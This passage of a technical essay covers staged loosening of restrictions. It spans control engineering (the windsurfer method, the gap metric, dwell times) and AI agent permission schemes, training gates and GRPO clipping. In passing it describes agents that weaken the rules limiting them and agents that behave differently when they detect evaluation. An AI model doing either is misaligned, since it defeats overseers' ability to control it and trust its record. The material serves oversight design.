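A gate can still give up one of the two goals. A gate that rejects everything is perfectly reliable. So is one that requires a valid proof of improvement, though it will miss infinitely many real improvements. Ng and Kim made a similar choice. They cite a proof that no general method can determine whether the state stays bounded, even for a learner that switches between only two controllers. Their monitor avoids this problem by blocking some switches that would have been harmless.

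Time limits also block the construction. If the gate runs each candidate for at most $T$ steps, the gate takes longer than $T$. A candidate that runs the gate inside itself therefore runs out of time and scores 0. With a finite number of proposals, the gate can then accept every improvement and nothing else, as measured by the time-limited score.

Real training agents have time limits and finite budgets, so the paper's example of a time-limited benchmark, whose score rises while the program gets worse, is more relevant to them than the self-referring candidate. LLMZero's general-science run is a small real case of this problem.

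How strict a gate should be depends on how much harm a mistake can do. When a developer can return to a saved model and has fresh tests to detect the mistake, a loose gate wastes some computing time but lets the agent explore. A change to the goal weights or the safety tests should require a strict gate or a person's decision, because such a change can also hide the evidence that something went wrong. The theorem does not cover gates that consult people, who also make mistakes.

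The agent must not be able to change the gate either. Wang and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for measured improvement may gain by weakening the rule that limits it. They propose making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring that any change to it preserve the same cap, though they acknowledge that this last requirement would itself need protection. LLMZero uses a simple form of outside enforcement. Its proposer can change any setting in the training configuration, but not the reward or the validation questions.

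## Schedules for loosening restrictions

New controllers and new AI systems usually start under tight limits because nobody knows yet how they will behave. Tight limits reduce performance, so people eventually loosen them. They can do so based on elapsed time, a record of success, or a measurement of how close the system is to instability. These schedules lead to very different results on the same plant.

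### The windsurfer method

The engineer who wanted a gain of 200 relied on a model that fitted the data at a gain of 10 but omitted a lag that mattered at 200. In 1991 Brian Anderson and Robert Kosut proposed a way to avoid this, in which the performance required of the controller increases only as fast as the model improves. Kosut traces the idea in *Iterative Adaptive Control* (2001) to his first attempts at windsurfing, when he learned mostly by falling. A beginner can control only slow movements of the board. With practice they learn how it responds to faster ones, and they may learn most about these just before a fall.

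Lee, Anderson and colleagues (1993), in *A new approach to adaptive robust control*, turned this into an algorithm that gradually widens the loop's *bandwidth*, the range of frequencies over which the output follows the command. A loop with a low bandwidth ignores fast commands, so it depends only on the slow behaviour of the plant, which is the easiest part to model. Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson, in *The Windsurfer Approach to Iterative Control and Identification Using an H∞ Algorithm*, later set out a version that leaves less to the engineer's judgement. In outline, it works like this:

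1. Run the plant with a cautious controller that keeps it stable, and fit a model to the data.
2. Choose a first bandwidth far below any awkward feature of the model. If the model rings at some frequency, start at a tenth of that frequency.
3. Design a controller for this bandwidth, and check on the model that it meets the targets, including limits on its response to disturbances and on the control effort.
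4. Compare how the plant and the model behave with this controller. If they agree and the design meets its targets, widen the bandwidth by 10% and go back to step 3.
5. If either check fails, discard the latest controller, return to the previous one and fit a new model. Stop when even a new model allows no further widening.

They tried the method on a simulated robot arm that rings at about 3 radians per second, starting from a bandwidth of 0.1. At 1.0, the design still met its targets on the model, but the mismatch between model and arm had risen slightly above its starting value, so they fitted a second model. They used that model up to 8.2, then fitted a third and reached 11.2, where the design could no longer meet its targets. The process took about 50 small steps but only three models.

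An earlier version of the method had reached a bandwidth of 12 on the same arm, about 7% more. However, its final controller behaved very differently on the arm than on the model, with a mismatch of 2.15 compared with 0.26 for the newer version, so the extra bandwidth was mostly theoretical.

Kosut points out two limits of such methods. First, data can rule out a model or a controller but can't prove that it will work, so passing a test justifies only the next small step. Second, repeated fitting and redesign may not lead to the best controller, even with unlimited data, because each fit takes the current controller as given.

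### How large a change is safe

Testing a new controller on the plant is itself a risk. To limit it, the engineer needs to know beforehand that the change is too small to destabilise the loop. The *gap metric* provides such a test for linear plants. In the version due to Glenn Vinnicombe, the distance between two plants with one input and one output is

$$\delta(P_1,P_2) = \max_\omega \frac{|P_1-P_2|}{\sqrt{1+|P_1|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|P_2|^2}},$$

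where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the plants' responses at frequency $\omega$. (The formula applies only if the two responses also satisfy a condition on how they wind around each other. Otherwise the distance is 1, the maximum.) A stable loop with plant $P$ and controller $C$ has the margin

$$b(P,C) = \min_\omega \frac{|1+PC|}{\sqrt{1+|P|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C|^2}}.$$

If $\delta(P_1,P_2)$ is smaller than $b(P_1,C)$, a controller that stabilises $P_1$ also stabilises $P_2$. A plant close to this limit may still oscillate badly before it settles, so a cautious rule accepts only plants with

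$$\delta(P_1,P_2) < 0.3\,b(P_1,C).$$

The engineer's first two models, $1/(s+1)$ and the same plant with an extra lag of a tenth of a second, are 0.085 apart. Whether that matters depends on the gain:

| Gain | Margin with the first model | 0.3 of the margin | Is a distance of 0.085 acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.21 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | The loop is stable, but the cautious rule rejects it |
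| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | No guarantee of stability |

This agrees with what the engineer saw at gains of 1 and 10.

The same theorem applies to a change of controller. A new controller $C'$ is safe if $\delta(C,C')$ is less than $b(P,C)$, or less than 0.3 of it under the cautious rule. The real plant, which goes unstable at a gain of about 122, has a margin of 0.066 at a gain of 10. The full margin certifies a jump to a gain of about 30 and the cautious rule certifies one to about 12.5, so neither certifies a jump to 200. Under the cautious rule, the permitted step shrinks from 50% of the current gain at a gain of 1 to 25% at 10 and 6.5% at 60. An engineer who measures the margin again before each step therefore raises the gain by smaller percentages as it nears the limit.

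The margin has to come from the real plant, though. The engineer's first model would have given 0.10 instead of 0.066, because it omitted the lags that reduced the margin.

Nobody has a comparable certificate for a neural network in training. The theorem assumes a fixed linear plant, but the sharpness of a loss changes during the run. A developer can still try each small change in a copy of the run before going further.

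### Waiting before the next change

Switching between controllers too quickly can be dangerous even if each controller is safe. In Ng and Kim's example, two controllers alternate, and each amplifies a disturbance before damping it. If the system switches too early, it passes the enlarged disturbance to the other controller.

A *minimum waiting time* prevents this. After $n$ steps with either controller, a disturbance can have grown by a factor of at most about $10n\times0.9^{\,n-1}$. This falls below 1 at 63 steps, so if the system always waits at least that long, disturbances shrink from one switch to the next.

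But waiting is a bad idea when the current controller is causing harm. A better rule lets the system return to the cautious controller at any time, but then makes it stay there longer. In this example, 102 steps with the cautious controller are enough to cancel the worst growth from the other controller, no matter how early the system switches back.

Waiting also makes the evidence about the new controller more reliable, because the plant's behaviour just after a switch still reflects the previous one. Kosut notes that this effect fades only if data are collected over a long period.

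Hysteresis, which the phase controller of Shi and colleagues also used, keeps noise from causing repeated switches. Suppose a supervisor scores each controller by adding up its errors, and uses the one with the lowest score. With 10% hysteresis, it switches only when the current controller's score is at least 10% above the lowest other score. A controller's score therefore rises by at least 10% between being selected and being replaced. If the scores start at 1 or more and the best controller's score never exceeds 100, the supervisor can select each controller at most 49 times, so the switching eventually stops.

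### Four schedules on one plant

Suppose the engineer returns to the plant with the limit of 122 and reviews the gain once a week, starting from 10. The loop works well for ten weeks. Then an actuator starts to wear, and the shortest lag grows from 0.01 to 0.05 seconds over the next ten weeks, which lowers the limit from 122 to 35. For simplicity, let the margin now be the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. The engineer can measure it with a small test signal.

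| Schedule | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Add 5 every week | Unstable during week 12, at a gain of 70 |
| Record of success | Double the gain after every week in which the loop always settled | Unstable in week 4, at a gain of 160 |
| Measured margin | Raise the gain by 25% if the margin would still be at least 2 | Reaches 60 in week 8 and stays there; unstable during week 13 |
| Measured margin with automatic re-tightening | The same, but also lower the gain every week if the margin has fallen below 2 | Reaches 60 in week 8, falls to 17 by week 20 and never becomes unstable |

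The calendar takes no account of the plant. Without the wear, it would still have passed the limit in week 23.

The record of success fails as a guide even sooner, because the loop settles at every gain below 122. At a gain of 80, each swing is still 68% as large as the one before, which shows that the loop is close to instability. But it settles within a few seconds, so the week is recorded as a success. An engineer could measure the stability margin by looking at how fast the swings die out.

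The third schedule checks the margin only to decide whether to loosen the restriction further. It stops checking once it reaches 60, so it doesn't detect the actuator's wear. The fourth keeps measuring the margin and gives up performance to stay stable. Its steady error rises from 1.6% to 5.5%, which may be unwelcome but also shows that the actuator needs repair.

Weekly re-tightening works here only because the wear is slow. If the lag jumped to 0.05 seconds while the gain was 60, each swing would be about 80% larger than the one before, with three swings every second. To handle such a jump, the system would also need a fast trigger, such as an oscillation detector that drops the gain at once. After a repair, the gain should rise only when the margin has stayed well above 2 for some weeks, or measurement noise will move it up and down.

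AI developers use similar schedules. One project widened PPO's clip range by step count, which is a calendar schedule. LLMZero's agent loosened settings when it judged from the training curves that a run had stalled. Shi and colleagues' phase controller is closest to the fourth schedule because it tightens and loosens in response to measurements, but its thresholds do not come from a measured stability limit.

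### What a clean record proves

A record of success is the easiest evidence to collect, and it is weaker than it looks. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, it gets through all of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}\ \text{ for large } n.$$

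After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would fail about 100 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 actions takes 30,000 clean trials. After the four clean weeks before the plant went unstable, the bound was still 53% per week (for so few trials, the exact formula gives a lower figure than $3/n$), and it applied only to the gains the engineer had already used.

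The last point matters most for loosening restrictions, because a loosened system always works under new conditions. Drafting 3,000 emails without a mistake is little evidence of how an agent will behave when it can send them, because drafts have no consequences and nobody replies to them.

Trials are often not independent either. If 300 test questions consist of 100 questions in three wordings each, and the agent responds the same way to all three wordings, the bound is 3% instead of 1%. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If its developer allows ten attempts and counts any pass, that chance rises to about 40%.

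### Relaxed clipping

Early success with relaxed clipping in GRPO can be misleading, and a developer who loosens limits based on past success may see no reason to stop before training collapses. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) wanted to save time by generating answers rarely and reusing each batch for 1,024 updates instead of the usual four or so. With the normal clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping excluded more and more tokens from the updates as the model changed, and accuracy levelled off early. When they widened the range to between 0 and 5, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model learned much faster at first but collapsed partway through the run.

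Training makes tokens less likely in answers that score below average for their prompt. For these tokens, the ratio of new probability to old stayed close to 1 on average in stable runs but fell sharply in the runs that collapsed, which made it a warning signal.

Tian and colleagues then looked for the updates that caused the collapse. They marked each token in a below-average answer whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. Leaving out only these tokens did not prevent the collapse, but leaving out the tokens that came after them did. Suppose the model has become 10,000 times less likely to write the fiftieth token of an answer. It will now almost never reach the fifty-first, but GRPO weights that token by its own ratio, which may still be near 1. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of words in a context the model almost never produces.

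To fix this, the algorithm checks below-average answers at every update and vetoes the whole answer for as long as it contains a marked token. With the veto and the wide clip range, the method matched or exceeded the average accuracy of standard GRPO on four of five models and took about a third less time on average. The general limit could stay loose because the veto automatically applied a narrower one where the trouble started. All of these results come from mathematics problems, so the same threshold may not work for other tasks.

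### Permissions for AI agents

After training, the most important restrictions are on what an agent may do without asking. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation lets it do, and defines five levels of permission. At the first level, the agent performs a bounded task only when a person asks for it. At the third, it carries out whole workflows under supervision, and at the fifth, it has operational authority within set policies. According to the paper, most real applications will probably stay at the first three levels.

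Many developers and regulators favour *graduated autonomy*, in which people approve fewer of an agent's actions as it proves reliable. They differ on what counts as proof. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for agents with good reputation scores, but only for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, it recommends permissions that adapt to the risk, and it calls for automatic revocation.

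*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an explicit promotion rule. For each skill separately, an agent progresses from watching a professional to drafting, then to acting with approval, and finally to acting alone. It moves up a level only if its correction rate is below a threshold and lower than it was three review periods earlier, its quality score is high enough (where a validated scorer exists), and a person approves. It is demoted automatically if its correction rate gets too high or its inputs become too unfamiliar.

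If the rule is read literally, an agent that needed no corrections in either period cannot be promoted, because zero is not lower than zero. More seriously, as Weber and Taneja themselves point out, few corrections may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs contain errors. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten errors will correct 9% of the outputs. If the reviewer becomes careless and catches only two out of ten, that figure falls to 2%, and the agent appears to have improved although it has not changed.

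They recommend occasionally planting known errors to check the reviewer. If the reviewer finds only a fifth of the planted errors, a correction rate of 2% suggests a true error rate of about 10%. Planting errors is a kind of probing, like the test signals that provide persistent excitation in adaptive control, but it measures the sensor, which here is the reviewer. In their pilot experiment, another AI model scored outputs on 40 to 60 prompts per condition. The experiment did not test promotion.

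*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes numerical conditions for giving coding agents more autonomy. Before an agent may coordinate several sessions or sub-agents by itself, at least 95% of the tasks it marks as complete should have independent evidence of completion. In 45 real sessions by one developer, only 42% did, and an estimated 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. Even these figures may overstate the agents' reliability, because the prototype recorded whether a check ran but not whether the code passed. The proposed autonomy levels, with automatic demotion when the figures worsen, are untested.

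### An agent that cannot promote itself

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a scheme in which a person or organisation sets a ceiling on an agent's authority, and a separate system decides how much authority the current evidence supports, up to that ceiling. The agent may ask for more authority, but it cannot judge the evidence, approve its own promotion or change the ceiling. The evidence should come from sources outside the agent's control, such as protected logs or hidden tests. Shajari also suggests demoting agents faster than promoting them, with hysteresis or a cool-down period to prevent oscillation.

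The scheme treats evidence as valid only for the conditions it came from. In a simulated test, a trading agent could place orders of up to $10,000 by itself while the market resembled the one in its evaluation. When the market moved into an unfamiliar state, the system withdrew permission for live trading, and the agent could only propose orders of up to $1,000. The system restored the original permissions when the market returned to familiar conditions. A schedule based only on the agent's record would not have changed its limits, because the agent had not changed.

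The result also depended on the policy people had chosen. Given the same situation and evidence, a more tolerant policy still allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The scheme makes such choices explicit but does not show which is right.

A second test covered approvals that go out of date. The agent received permission for an order, but its authority shrank before the order went out. The system rejected the order because the permission carried an old version number. Without such a check, approved actions still in the queue could run after restrictions had tightened again.

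These tests show that authority can shrink and recover in one simulated setting. They did not cover the step that matters most for a loosening schedule, in which an agent starts with little authority and earns more. The scheme also can't respond to changes its sensors miss. Shajari warns that an agent may behave differently if it can tell an evaluation from real operation, so a long clean record may show only how the agent behaves when tested.

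### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for a narrower version of this problem. Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to AI medical software already on sale, such as retraining its model, may have to submit a new application. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and the expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application.

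For a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least as many cases as the current one on a separate test set and raises no more false alarms. The manufacturer must not release a version that fails. A change outside the plan, such as also looking for tumours, generally needs a new application.

The manufacturer commits to the test before seeing the results, so it cannot keep trying different criteria until the product passes. The plan also keeps the product within its *intended use*, so evidence from the original approval remains relevant. Like the windsurfer method, the plan involves small changes, a test after each one and an older version to return to. But the FDA reviews the plan and not each test, so the protection depends on whether the test set represents the patients who will later use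 the product.

Developers of general-purpose agents cannot define an intended use so narrowly. Their published rules often tie supervision to the type of action instead of the agent's record. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon Web Services recommends starting agents under mandatory human oversight and automatically reducing their autonomy after a security event.

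A developer could write a similar plan for an agent that tunes training. The plan might let the agent vary the learning rate and the KL penalty within ranges that the developer has tried in copies of the run. A fixed set of tests might follow each change, with an automatic return to the last good model if the tests fail. A person would have to approve changes to the goal weights, the tests or the plan itself. The developer would still need to retest the permitted ranges regularly, because the stability limit can move during the run.
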